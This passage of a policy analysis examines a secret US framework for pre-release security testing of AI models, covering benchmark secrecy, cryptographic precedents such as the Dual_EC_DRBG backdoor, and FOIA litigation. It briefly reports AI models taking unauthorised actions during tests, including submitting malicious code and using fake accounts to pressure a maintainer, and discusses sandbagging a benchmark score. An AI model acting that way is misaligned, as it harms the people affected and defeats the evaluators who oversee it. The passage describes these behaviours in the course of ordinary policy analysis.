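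The European Union is in a different position because its AI Office has legal powers. Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act allow the office to request information about general-purpose models and to evaluate them, with independent experts if it wishes. RUSI contrasts this published basis with the June order's classified threshold. It also notes that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because the office is a regulator. If the August framework did restrict sharing, a developer might have to choose between a European legal demand and its promises to Washington, though this conflict is so far hypothetical.

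European officials have said little in public about the framework. European leaders met Trump and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, around the G7 summit in June, but RUSI reports that they did not discuss the directive against Fable and Mythos. Europe's industrial plans are more explicit. The European Commission had just announced a package on technological sovereignty, and a British group including BAE Systems and Thales UK planned a "fully sovereign" frontier model.

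Hurel argues that the shutdown further encouraged such plans by showing that allied users could lose a model overnight. The plans were probably already in preparation before 12 June, but the shutdown must have made them easier to defend. Other governments may turn to open models instead. Singapore's national AI programme, for example, already builds on Alibaba's Qwen.

### Customers

A hospital that uses a closed model has no copy of its own, so it loses the model as soon as the developer switches it off. De Mooy says that universities, health systems and banks now have an "uncertain dependency" on frontier models. This harm is documented. In June, every Fable customer lost the model without warning for about nineteen days.

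Customers would want to know what could cause another withdrawal, how much notice they would get and what would have to happen before the model returned. Publishing the August framework would answer only some of these questions, because the Commerce Department's export controls are separate from it.

Having a second supplier would have helped only partly in June. From 26 to 30 June, Fable was still unavailable and OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to its approved partners, so customers who weren't approved partners could not get the newest model from either company. Older models were still available and were probably good enough for most office work.

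Customers outside the United States have more reason to worry, since the June directive was aimed at foreign nationals. Some American companies have tried to reassure them. RUSI notes that Microsoft promised to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend cloud operations in Europe. A court challenge might help against a long suspension, but probably not against one as short as Fable's.

An open-weight model avoids the problem because nobody can switch off a downloaded copy. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), Senator Kirsten Gillibrand wrote before the August meeting that the administration's policy was "pushing the world to Chinese alternatives". RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence company, warned that limits on releases and exports could hand foreign sales to Chinese rivals. The argument is sound, but I can't say how many customers have switched for this reason. Fortune describes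 American companies moving to Chinese models because they are cheaper, and those companies might have moved anyway.

### The public

Most people will never run security tests on a frontier model or apply for early access to one. They need to know whether testers found something dangerous and whether anyone fixed it before release, but almost everything they can learn comes from the testers and the companies whose models are tested.

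Lantern's developer and its testers both have reasons to give an incomplete account. The developer wants to sell Lantern and has little reason to publish a worrying score. The testers have promised confidentiality and need the developer's cooperation next time. The reported halt to CAISI's publications removed one check on the companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that campaigns for stricter rules, objected in a post quoted by Nolan: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work."

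The loss of information is well documented, but its consequences are not. The secret tests may be excellent, and officials may have persuaded developers to fix serious problems. Officials may also have found little or given in to developers, and the public has no good way to tell which happened. Leicht fears this will get worse, because once important findings are classified, intelligence agencies can keep arguing that only they know enough to make policy.

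Companies sometimes publish embarrassing facts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their models broke into other organisations' systems, though each company had considerable control over what it disclosed and when. On 9 October the administration's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents, according to The Straits Times. These reports may help officials, but they will help the public only if someone publishes them.

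Testers can publish their own failures too. In August AISI disclosed that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its tests. AISI (2026) explained in a later investigation that, in the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The institute reported no real-world harm. The public therefore learned about these actions by two American models from a British government body. Less than two months after the disclosure, news emerged that Washington had asked American developers to make that body wait.

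## What has to stay secret in a security test, and what does not

Critics of the August framework mostly accept that some secrecy is justified. Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, agrees that officials should not release information that would help someone carry out a cyberattack. De Mooy, the policy consultant, expects some technical detail of the benchmark to stay classified. Both object to hiding the whole framework. Whether they are right depends on which part of a test is withheld, because a list of definitions would help a criminal much less than a list of unfixed flaws.

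### The parts of a test

An attacker would learn almost nothing from the scope and definitions. A developer could use them to design a product that falls outside the rules, but the developers in the August meetings may already know enough to do that. Secrecy mainly keeps the definitions from their smaller competitors and the public.

The threshold is more sensitive. The imaginary model Lantern solves 64 of its 100 hacking tasks, and officials review any model that solves 60 or more. A developer that knew both numbers could weaken Lantern until it solved 59. If this actually reduced Lantern's hacking ability, the public would get a slightly less dangerous model, which is roughly the purpose of a threshold. It would be worse if the developer lowered the score without lowering the ability, a practice called sandbagging. Lantern would have to recognise the test to do this, so knowing the threshold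 would not be enough.

A developer that knows a few of the tasks might be able to keep its model from being reviewed. Suppose seven of the 100 tasks leak and the developer trains its model, Lantern, to fail them. If Lantern still solves 64% of the other 93, its expected score is 59.5, and it probably escapes review although it is as dangerous as before. Leaks can also raise scores. If 30 tasks and their solutions got into the training data of an equally skilled model, it might solve all 30 and about 45 of the rest, for a score of 75. Officials would then think it much more capable than Lantern. Some tasks may also contain working attacks, which is another reason to keep them secret.

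Outsiders could catch mistakes such as missing scaffolding if they could read the test method. But if the testers had copied a technique that only the NSA knew, publishing the full method would reveal it.

Detailed findings can be the most dangerous part of a security test to publish. If a report described the steps Lantern took to break into a particular hospital records program, attackers could follow them until the maintainers fixed the flaw. After that, the report would help other suppliers look for similar mistakes. Findings about equipment that nobody can update may need to stay secret for longer.

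The outcome and duration of a review are much safer to reveal. News that an unreleased model had far exceeded the threshold might encourage a foreign intelligence service to steal it, but once the model is on sale, anyone can try it. De Mooy would allow specific technical findings to be classified, but not the existence, duration or outcome of a review.

| Part of the test | What an attacker or a cheating developer would gain | What the public would gain | What needs secrecy |
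|---|---|---|---|
| Scope and definitions | Almost nothing for an attacker; a developer could design around them | Developers could tell whether a model is covered, and anyone could point out gaps | Usually nothing |
| Threshold | A score to stay under, and a hint of what officials think their defences can withstand | Developers could plan, and Congress could debate whether it is too high | Only details that would expose a specific weak point |
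| Test method | Possibly a new attack technique | Experts could find mistakes such as missing scaffolding | Techniques that are not yet public |
| Individual test items | A way to fake a score, and sometimes a working attack | A direct check on whether the tasks are any good | Nearly all items still in use |
| Detailed findings | Directions to unrepaired flaws | Defenders could make repairs, and buyers could compare models | Flaws that nobody has repaired yet |
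| Outcome and duration | Before release, a reason to steal the model; afterwards, very little | Customers would know whether officials had found a problem | Little once the model is on sale |

### The case for a secret framework

A defender of the White House could reply that these parts are hard to keep separate. If officials published a definition that covered any model able to disable a certain type of water-treatment controller, attackers would learn which controller officials were worried about. A threshold can also reveal something about defences, since officials presumably set it near the point where they expect serious harm to begin. An adversary could learn a good deal by combining facts that might each look harmless to the official who released them.

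It is also easier to correct too much secrecy than too little. Officials can publish in October what they withheld in August, but they cannot take back a document that Chinese or Russian intelligence has copied. When they are still learning what the models can do and have only 60 days to write the rules, it is reasonable for them to hold back anything they are unsure about.

In an opinion column the day after the August meeting, Semafor's technology writer argued that the real use of the guidelines is to give the government a head start on new capabilities. These could be valuable for offensive cyber operations as well as defence, and a government would want to keep that private anyway. Officials would be less likely to give this reason in public.

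These arguments apply best to test items and findings. They are weak reasons for withholding a general definition of "state-of-the-art". Londoño sees no justification for keeping such definitions or the evaluation criteria secret, and thinks targeted restrictions could protect the dangerous details. Londoño goes too far if "criteria" includes the scoring rule for each task. But Londoño's argument about the definitions is hard to rebut, particularly since people from several companies have apparently already heard them discussed.

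Londoño's broader complaint is that a secret evaluation cannot serve its purpose, which is to give the public a second opinion on a company's safety claims. If a bank's system later fails, the bank should be able to tell whether it installed the model badly or the testers missed a fault in the model. Without published criteria, people can also suspect officials of favouritism or spite. It is also unclear whether a developer that makes a false safety claim could still be liable for the damage after the government has approved the model.

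These are good reasons to publish the criteria and the outcomes, but they don't support Londoño's further suggestion that a framework like this one is worse than none. Testing is meant to prevent break-ins as well as build public trust. A secret test can still find a flaw in Lantern and lead its developer to fix it, which makes the hospital that later uses Lantern safer even if it never hears about the test.

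The Semafor column argues instead that the government isn't hiding a settled testing method, because "there isn't a ball to hide yet". It accepts that a secret process does not inspire confidence, and that nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods. But it compares the science of testing AI models to early aviation, which took decades of accidents, research and regulation to become safe, and says private companies have more of the knowledge than the government does.

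This is plausible for the August framework, which participants found short on guidance. It is less convincing for testing as a whole, since CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May and must have worked out some methods. If the column is right, the case for secrecy is weaker. An unfinished method contains few valuable secrets and probably many mistakes, and outside experts would be most useful before officials and companies get used to the method. Officials may prefer to keep an embarrassing draft private, but that is not a security reason for withholding it.

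### Published thresholds in export control

American export controls on dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, combine public rules with secret knowledge. De Mooy points out that for decades these controls have used published thresholds, such as key lengths for encryption and performance figures for computing hardware, while the government has kept its assessment methods classified.

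A key is the secret number used to encrypt and decrypt a message. Its length in bits determines how many keys an attacker may have to try. A 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number. If a rule applies to products with keys longer than 56 bits, an exporter can tell whether it applies by counting the bits. A foreign government can read the rule too, and may guess that American codebreakers find shorter keys easier to break, but it doesn't learn what machines or mathematical shortcuts they use.

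The AI equivalent is harder to write because nobody can count a model's hacking ability the way an exporter counts bits. Announcing a threshold of "60 of our 100 secret tasks" would not help Lantern's developer, who cannot run them. De Mooy therefore suggests that officials publish the kinds of automated cyber capability that trigger a review, maintain a public screen based on computing power or capability, and keep the detailed attack tests classified.

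Computing power is the obvious screen because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins. De Mooy notes that the previous federal threshold was 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training, and that the European Union uses 10²⁵. Developers can easily game this screen. A developer planning to use 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations could stop at 0.99 × 10²⁶, then make up the lost capability with more efficient methods or cheap additional training. De Mooy accepts this and treats computing power as an administrative screen that officials should pair with capability tests and update as the technology changes.

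The worry about gaming is well founded, but it is not clearly a reason to keep the threshold secret. If three companies in a row trained models to just under a public threshold, researchers could point this out and officials could move the threshold. A company that had learned a secret threshold in a private meeting could also train to just under it, with much less risk that anyone outside government would notice.

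The June order probably allows officials to publish a threshold. The White House text calls only the benchmarking process classified, so officials could describe the threshold in general terms while keeping the tests behind it secret.

### The Data Encryption Standard

Cryptography offers a better test of these arguments than export control. NIST and the NSA have been involved in civilian encryption standards for about fifty years, and outsiders have learned several of the agencies' secrets.

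In the early 1970s, few people outside military and intelligence organisations knew much about ciphers. The National Bureau of Standards, as NIST was then called, wanted a cipher to protect sensitive but unclassified data and asked the NSA to help evaluate proposals. IBM supplied the only suitable design. According to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, the bureau published the full specification in March 1975, asked for comments and held two public workshops. The Data Encryption Standard (DES) became official in 1977.

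IBM withheld the reasons behind the design of the S-boxes, eight tables that each turn six bits into four. Without them, the cipher would be simple enough to solve with ordinary algebra. IBM had changed them during the NSA's evaluation, and scientists at the second workshop complained that they could not fully assess DES without the design criteria. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978), IBM replied that the NSA had asked it not to discuss sensitive information learned during testing. Some critics suspected that the agency had put in a trap door, a hidden weakness that would let it read other people's messages.

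The committee's staff interviewed scientists and officials and concluded that the NSA had not tampered with the algorithm, although it had convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient. The full study was also classified, so critics had little reason to be satisfied.

A proper explanation came in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994). Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, wrote that by 1974 the team knew about a powerful attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker has the target machine encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. The unknown key affects both messages in a pair equally, so it cancels out when the attacker compares what goes into an S-box. The attacker can then follow how the differences spread through the cipher's 16 rounds and find patterns that reveal parts of the key.

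IBM had designed the DES S-boxes to resist differential cryptanalysis. Publishing the design criteria would have revealed the method to other countries, which could have used it against many weaker ciphers. Don Coppersmith, who gave this account, helped design DES and had a stake in its reputation, but readers did not have to rely on him alone. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir had already published the method independently, and their best attack on DES needed about 160 trillion chosen messages, too many to be practical. NIST also concludes that the S-box changes strengthened the cipher.

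The critics were right that the key was too short. At the first workshop, in 1976, one scientist predicted that by 1990 someone could build a machine for $72 million that would try every 56-bit key within a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built one for about $130,000 that took 4.5 days on average to find a key. Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011) quotes a member of an NSA evaluation team as saying the agency wanted DES to be as strong as possible because American banks and the government would use it. That account fits the S-boxes well but is hard to reconcile with the agency's support for a shorter key. The evaluator explained the shorter key by saying that nobody expected DES to last as long as it did.

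The critics could see the length of the key, and their objection to it was sound. But the reasons for the S-boxes' design were secret, and critics suspected a weakness in what IBM had designed to strengthen the cipher. The secrecy protected a valuable technique for about fifteen years, but it also caused lasting distrust of a well-designed cipher. It was still much narrower than the secrecy around the August framework, because anyone could read the whole algorithm and try to break it.

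### Dual_EC_DRBG

Almost thirty years later, the NSA again asked people to accept part of a standard without an explanation, and this time the suspicion was almost certainly justified. The case involved Dual_EC_DRBG, a pseudorandom number generator, which stretches a small amount of true randomness into a long series of unpredictable numbers. Encryption software uses these numbers as keys, so anyone who can predict them can read the messages.

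The generator uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a curve whose points can be added together and multiplied by whole numbers. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but working backwards from the result to the number is impractical. At each step, the generator multiplies both points by a secret number s, then uses sQ to produce its output and sP to produce the next secret number.

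Suppose the person who chose the points kept a number d for which P = dQ. That person can recover the point sQ from the output after guessing a few missing bits. Multiplying it by d gives d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, which reveals the next secret number and therefore everything the generator produces afterwards. Whoever holds d has a backdoor, and nobody else can tell from the standard whether anyone holds it.

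*Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reconstructs how the Dual EC random number generator became a standard. In October 2004, John Kelsey of NIST asked Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a NIST workshop, where the point Q came from. Johnson answered that Q was in essence the public half of a random private key. Generating Q another way would have made it much harder for the designers to know the private key, but Johnson wrote that the NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and that "I was not allowed to publicly discuss it". The exchange became public only in 2014. According to Kelsey, the NSA said it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way".

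NIST published a draft in December 2005 and gave the public six and a half weeks to comment. Researchers in Norway and the Netherlands showed that the generator's output was measurably biased, but NIST made the generator a standard in June 2006. In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft announced that it might contain a backdoor. NIST did not withdraw it, saying there was no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers.

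In September 2013, the New York Times reported that classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. In December, Reuters reported that the agency had paid the security company RSA $10 million in a deal that made the generator the default in one of its products. Dozens of commercial software libraries also offered it. Nobody has publicly produced the number d, so the backdoor is still technically a suspicion, but Bernstein and colleagues make a very strong case that it exists.

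This history is also a reason not to expect too much from public comment. NIST published a draft and received serious objections, but the generator still became a standard because NIST relied on the NSA for expertise it lacked and nothing forced it to act on the criticism. In one internal draft, Kelsey asked for help from "one of the NSA guys" and admitted he had reached the limit of his own competence. Publication did allow outsiders to discover the problem, which they could not have done if NIST had kept the algorithm secret as well. Many cryptographers stopped trusting the generator in 2007, six years before the leaks.

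The June order gives the NSA the main role in setting the threshold. The NSA breaks into foreign systems, so a model that finds unknown flaws is useful to it, and it may want to use a flaw before anyone repairs it. Nothing so far suggests that the NSA has misused its role in the August framework, but after Dual_EC_DRBG, it is reasonable to want someone outside the agency to check.

### The unexplained seeds

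In the third case, there seems to have been nothing worth hiding. In 2000 NIST adopted a set of elliptic curves that much of the internet now uses for digital signatures. The designers started each curve from a seed, an arbitrary string of digits, and ran it through a scrambling function to get one of the curve's parameters. This was meant to show that nobody had picked the parameter by hand. But the NSA supplied the seeds "with no explanation or justification", according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026). Someone could in principle have tried enormous numbers of seeds until one produced a curve with a secret weakness.

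The best available story was that Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee, had made the seeds from a joke sentence asking for a pay rise and then forgotten the wording. When Solinas died in 2023, no one had found the sentence. That year the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty for it.

A team at Anthropic claimed the bounty for the NIST elliptic curve seeds on 15 October 2026 with the help of the company's Claude model. Valsorda (2026) explains in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* that the seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator, which the designers had started from the computer's clock. For P-256, the most widely used curve, the clock read 01:52:34 on 16 August 1997. Valsorda rewrote the procedure independently and reproduced the published seeds.

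This makes a deliberate weakness extremely unlikely. In 2017 the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange described a way to aim for a hypothetical class of weak curves, but it needed about 2⁷⁰ possible seeds. Even if the NSA could have picked any of the roughly 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, and then any of the first 16 suitable curves for each, it would have had about a billion options (2³⁰), roughly a trillionth of the number needed.

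The procedure produces about twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published, and nobody knows why the agency skipped the others. Valsorda's estimate already allows generously for this.

Most specialists had trusted the curves before the discovery. Still, Valsorda thinks the speculation harmed confidence in sound cryptography, especially among non-specialists. Robinson (2026), in *A Good Day for Cryptography*, also writes that such doubts chip away at trust. Robinson works for the nonprofit that received the bounty money, but few would dispute the point. A short note from the NSA in 2000 describing its method would have prevented a quarter-century of suspicion without helping any attacker.

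For years, outsiders knew much the same thing about all three standards, that the NSA had been involved and that somebody had withheld an explanation. The explanation turned out to be a real defensive secret for DES, very probably a backdoor for Dual_EC_DRBG, and a forgotten procedure for the curves. People who assumed the worst were right about only one of the three. The silence around the August framework is therefore poor evidence of either wrongdoing or good judgement.

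### Open competitions

NIST instead chose the successor to DES, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), through an open contest that began in 1997. Designers submitted 21 algorithms, 15 met the initial requirements, and in August 1999 NIST picked five finalists for further public analysis. Competing designers had good reason to look for weaknesses in one another's work. Before announcing the winner, NIST wrote that the process "virtually precludes suspicion of secret trap doors". NIST was praising its own work, but AES has lasted well since its adoption in 2001.

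The agency is using a similar process to choose digital signatures that should withstand quantum computers, which could break many current ones. In May 2026 it advanced nine candidates to the third round (The Hacker News, 2026). Two months later, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens one of them, HAWK. The attack did not affect any production system. The same project also improved an attack on a simplified, seven-round version of AES, but that attack was still impractical, and full AES uses at least ten rounds.

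HAWK's published design failed while it was still a candidate, which is how an open process should work. Dual_EC_DRBG, by contrast, was already a standard when Shumow and Ferguson announced that it might contain a backdoor, and companies kept shipping it for years.

### Where the comparison fails

The National Bureau of Standards required that the security of DES depend only on the secrecy of the key. That works because an attacker who knows how a good cipher operates still has to find the key, and a user can easily replace a stolen key. NIST later summed up its experience as "Security by obscurity does not work." This experience with ciphers does not by itself show that officials should publish the AI benchmark too.

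A benchmark can lose its value once people have read it. If Lantern's developer trains the model on the 100 tasks, the score no longer shows how Lantern would do against software it has never seen. The tasks are therefore more like a cipher's keys, and the test method is more like its algorithm. On that view, officials should publish most of the method and keep the current tasks secret.

The comparison is imperfect because a computer can generate a new key instantly, but a good hacking task may take an expert days to write and check. Testers also have to show the tasks to the model. If Lantern runs on its developer's servers, the developer may be able to record every question and answer. The party with the most to gain from cheating may then see the tasks while independent researchers don't. Running the test on government computers, or writing fresh tasks for each review, would help much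 more than hiding the framework's definitions.

Secrets about an AI model may also lose their value sooner than secrets about a cipher. Researchers can study a cipher for decades, and the NSA's secret about DES was still valuable after fifteen years. An AI model may have a successor within months. An open model could match Lantern's hacking skills about as quickly, and keeping the details of those skills secret would then protect very little.

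AI models are also replaced too quickly for each new release to go through a public contest on the scale of the one for AES, which took about four years from the start of the contest to adoption. Outside reviewers would do better to focus on the definitions, the threshold and the general test method, which can stay in use from one model to the next.

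## Using the law to get at the documents

Outsiders need a copy of the August framework to review its definitions. Their main legal tool for getting one is the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request records from a federal agency. The agency has 20 working days to respond and must release what it finds unless one of nine exemptions applies. If it refuses or does not answer, the requester can sue.

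FOIA covers only some of the offices close to the president. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office count as agencies. The White House Office, which includes the chief of staff, does not, and according to the Office of the National Cyber Director's *FOIA and Legal* page, the cyber office does not process requests for White House Office records. The public generally cannot request those records until five years after a president leaves office. If officials had kept the framework only in the chief of staff's files, nobody could have requested it before 2034.

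### The request and the lawsuit

On 7 August Protect Democracy, the nonprofit group that later sued, sent the same request to the cyber office, the science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) asked for the framework's text, records of the companies that had joined or been considered, and records of the legal authority behind it. It also asked for records on the participation terms, companies and legal authority of GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House had launched in July. Of the three agencies that led the work on the framework, the Treasury received a request but the NSA and CISA did not.

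The agencies were slow to respond, according to *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany* (El-Mallawany, 2026), a sworn statement by the group's counsel. The cyber office wrote on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The science office replied that it could not accept a request sent as an attachment, so El-Mallawany pasted the text into an email and sent it again. The Treasury and the Commerce bureau had not acknowledged the request by 1 September.

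The cyber office's excuse is believable. In its quarterly report, the Office of the National Cyber Director (2026) counted 144 backlogged requests and 110 processed in the quarter. At that rate, it would need about four months to clear the backlog, even with no new requests.

Protect Democracy sued on 1 September in the federal district court in Washington. Its *Complaint* (2026) says the group wants only the unclassified rules and the way officials grant access, not classified benchmarks or thresholds. It argues that this information goes stale within weeks, because each new model passes through the review before anyone outside can examine the rules.

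The group also asked the court for a preliminary injunction, an order issued before the main case is decided, that would require the agencies to hand over the records by 30 September. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) concedes that such orders are uncommon in FOIA cases but cites several, including one issued during the census count for records about the census and another issued during congressional hearings for records about warrantless wiretapping.

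The first release, 132 pages from the science office, came within two weeks. Marcus (2026) reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the office had blacked out nearly everything of interest. The pages did show that Michael Kratsios, the office's director, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. This was to be expected, since the June order required the lead agencies to consult the president's science adviser.

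On 15 September the two sides told the court that Protect Democracy had narrowed its request to four categories: the framework's text, the documents identifying trusted partners, the GOLD EAGLE terms given to AI companies, and the legal authority for both programmes. It no longer sought every record identifying the companies that had joined the framework or been considered for it. Neither the original request nor the narrowed one asked for earlier drafts or the companies' comments on them. So even if Protect Democracy won all the records it sought, they would not show who had persuaded officials to exempt open models.

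The Information reported that the administration had reached an agreement with the group in September but then declined to produce the key documents. On 30 October the cyber office, responding on behalf of all four agencies, withheld every record it had found.

### What the index revealed

The refusal was more informative than the 132 pages because it came with a Vaughn index. In this list, named after a 1973 case, an agency describes each withheld record and the exemption it claims, so that the requester can contest the withholding without having seen the records. The entries below come from *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an account of the letter and index by the news site Bot Mutiny.

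| Withheld record | Pages | Date | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", a Word document | 7 | 31 July 2026 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, including discussion of authorities with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel | 7 | 24 May 2026 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI labs identifying trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model | 46 | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 1, 3 and 4 |

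The framework's date supports the White House's statement that officials finished it by the deadline. Its length of seven pages is consistent with the participants' complaint that they got little guidance. A document that short could include definitions and some storage rules, but probably not a detailed account of how officials test a model.

The government cites the draft order as the record of its legal authority for both programmes. The draft is dated three days after Trump reportedly called off the May signing. If the search was thorough, the four agencies had no separate memorandum explaining the framework's legal basis. There may be an innocent reason for this, because officials need little legal authority to invite companies to do something voluntarily, though they would need much more to stop a company from releasing a model.

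The messages about trusted partners are the most revealing. The first is dated 25 June, the day before OpenAI released its limited preview of GPT-5.6 and more than a month before the date on the framework. The only Commerce Department letter among them may be the one that restored selected partners' access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. The messages continued until 17 September, so officials were still clearing partners after Protect Democracy sued.

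The index supports the anonymous accounts that the government decided who got models early. The government says it drew the partners from confidential customer lists submitted to the cyber office. This suggests that developers proposed names and officials approved them, though the index does not show whether officials rejected any. The index does not directly contradict the White House's claim that companies needed no permission to release their models, because clearing early users is different from approving a general release.

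The index lists no terms for GOLD EAGLE. Companies may have joined without written terms, or an agency outside the lawsuit may hold them.

### Whether the framework is properly classified

If the dispute continues, a judge will decide afresh whether each exemption applies. The agency "bears the burden of justifying its nondisclosures", as the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado put it in another FOIA case, but judges give officials' sworn statements a lot of weight when national security is involved. Judges can also read the disputed records in private, which would be easy here because there are only 60 pages. Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the withholdings as of 6 November.

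Exemption 1 covers national security secrets. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit (2025), restated that the information must meet the criteria of Executive Order 13526, which governs classification, and that officials must have classified it properly. An authorised official must make the decision, the information must fall into one of the order's categories, and the official must be able to describe the harm that disclosure would cause. Officials may not classify information just to avoid embarrassment.

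The cyber office said that disclosure could cause "grave damage" to national security, which is close to the "exceptionally grave damage" in the order's definition of Top Secret information. This claim is hard to reconcile with the White House official's remark in August, which implied that the framework was unclassified. Protect Democracy relies on that remark, but an unnamed official's comment to a reporter does not bind the government. Courts usually want an official, documented disclosure before they treat secret information as public.

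Finding out when officials classified the text would be more useful. The order allows them to classify a record after someone has requested it, but only if a senior official directs this document by document. If they classified the framework only after 7 August, they would have to show that they followed this procedure and explain why they had discussed the framework with companies three days before that date. The explanation would be easier if everyone at the briefing had a security clearance, or if officials had described only the unclassified parts.

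Even a properly classified document may contain parts that officials can release. FOIA requires agencies to disclose any portion that they can reasonably separate from the exempt material, and the D.C. Circuit expects trial judges to consider this even if neither side raises it. Suppose the framework covers a hacking model, such as the imaginary Lantern, if it solves 60 of 100 secret tasks. Officials could black out the number and release the definition of a closed model on the same page. The cyber office says that none of the 60 pages can be separated this way. If the press accounts are right that the document contains general definitions, that is a strong claim and a good reason for a judge to read the document.

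### Whether another law requires secrecy

Exemption 3 applies when another law requires an agency to keep information secret, so the argument depends on that law. In a September 2025 case summarised by the Justice Department (2025), the government relied on the protection for intelligence sources and methods. The judge found that Exemptions 1 and 3 raised essentially the same question in that situation.

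The government cites the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 for the August framework, but the purpose of that Act is to encourage companies to tell the government about cyberattacks by protecting what they share. It covers "cyber threat indicators", such as the digital fingerprint of a malicious program, and "defensive measures", such as a method of blocking it.

The framework does not fit this description well. Officials wrote it and showed it to companies, but the Act protects information that companies give to officials. A list of early customers isn't obviously a threat indicator either. The government may have a better explanation than the one in the index. For example, a passage in the framework might repeat a company's warning about a particular flaw. That would justify withholding the passage, but probably not all seven pages. Exemption 3 looks like the weakest of the government's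 claims.

### Whether a text shared with companies is still internal

Exemption 5 protects internal government documents that an agency would not have to hand over to an opponent in a lawsuit. The cyber office invoked three kinds of protection under it, covering deliberation before a decision, the president's communications, and lawyers' advice.

The protection for deliberation lets officials discuss bad ideas frankly without having to defend them in public, but it does not cover final decisions. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed a separate FOIA request, told the Daily Signal that "final agency decisions like this are textbook public records". A White House official had told Semafor that the framework was finished on schedule, before the companies' briefing, which supports Hammond's view that it is a final decision.

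But Forlini reported that the companies had reviewed the "current draft". In *U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a document's finality depends on whether the agency treats it as its settled position. The lack of a later version is not enough to make a draft final. If the messages sent to labs after 31 July show officials applying the framework to real models, it would be difficult to argue that the text is only a proposal.

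The government also faces difficulty because it discussed the framework with outsiders. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users* (2001), the department argued that letters from Native American tribes about a plan for sharing scarce water were internal because the tribes had been advising it. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because the tribes were arguing for their own share at other users' expense.

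AI developers also have interests of their own, so their written comments on the framework are unlikely to count as internal. Officials wrote the framework itself and could have kept it internal, but they may have given up that protection by showing it to companies. How much they gave up depends on what the companies saw, and accounts of the briefing disagree about this.

The government's best argument for withholding the documents is the protection for presidential communications, because it can cover final documents as well as drafts. An agency can withhold records of the president's confidential communications that are in its files, so Hammond went too far in telling the Daily Signal that the agencies involved "do not have executive privilege". But the protection has limits. In 2013 a federal judge ordered the State Department to release an unclassified presidential directive on global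 development, which officials had circulated widely as policy. A framework that officials discussed with Meta and Nvidia seems even less like confidential advice to the president.

Withholding the draft order is much easier to defend, because the document is an actual draft and includes an exchange with government lawyers. The names of the trusted partners may stay secret too. Exemption 4 protects commercial information that companies give the government and normally keep private, and customer lists are a typical example. If any of the 28 messages contain the criteria officials used to choose among the customers, the exemption would be a weaker reason to withhold those criteria.

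Protect Democracy therefore has a fairly good chance of getting at least part of the framework, but perhaps not soon. El-Mallawany says requests handled at the ordinary pace often take many months. An appeal could add more than a year, and by then officials may be using a different text.

### When outside advice has to be public

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires some groups that advise the government to work in the open. The agency that a group advises must file a charter, balance the members' points of view, announce meetings in advance and let the public attend. It must also make minutes and working papers available. Officials can close the parts of a meeting that deal with classified information or trade secrets, but they have to announce the closure and give a reason.

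The Act probably did not apply to the talks on the August framework. If it had, the public would at least have known who was advising the government and when. The Act covers groups that a president or agency sets up or uses to obtain advice. In a 1993 case about Hillary Clinton's health care task force, the D.C. Circuit said such a group needs a fairly fixed membership, an organised structure and a specific purpose, and must give its advice as a group. Officials who invite ten companies and ask each for its own opinion have not necessarily created an advisory committee. The government's rules also exclude meetings held only to exchange information.

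Companies can have considerable influence without triggering the Act. In 2001 Vice President Dick Cheney led a task force on energy policy whose official members all worked for the government. Two groups sued, alleging that energy executives and lobbyists had taken part so fully that they were members in practice. In 2005 the D.C. Circuit ruled that outsiders count as members only if they have a vote or a veto over the committee's decisions. Under that test, an executive could attend every meeting and propose much of the text without making the task force an advisory committee.

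Reports of the 4 August meeting describe a briefing on a text that officials had already called complete, and none mentions a vote or a joint recommendation. The three labs that reportedly commented on a draft in July may have done so separately. The legal position would be different if the same companies had met regularly in June and July and agreed on recommendations, but outsiders would need records of those meetings to show that they had.

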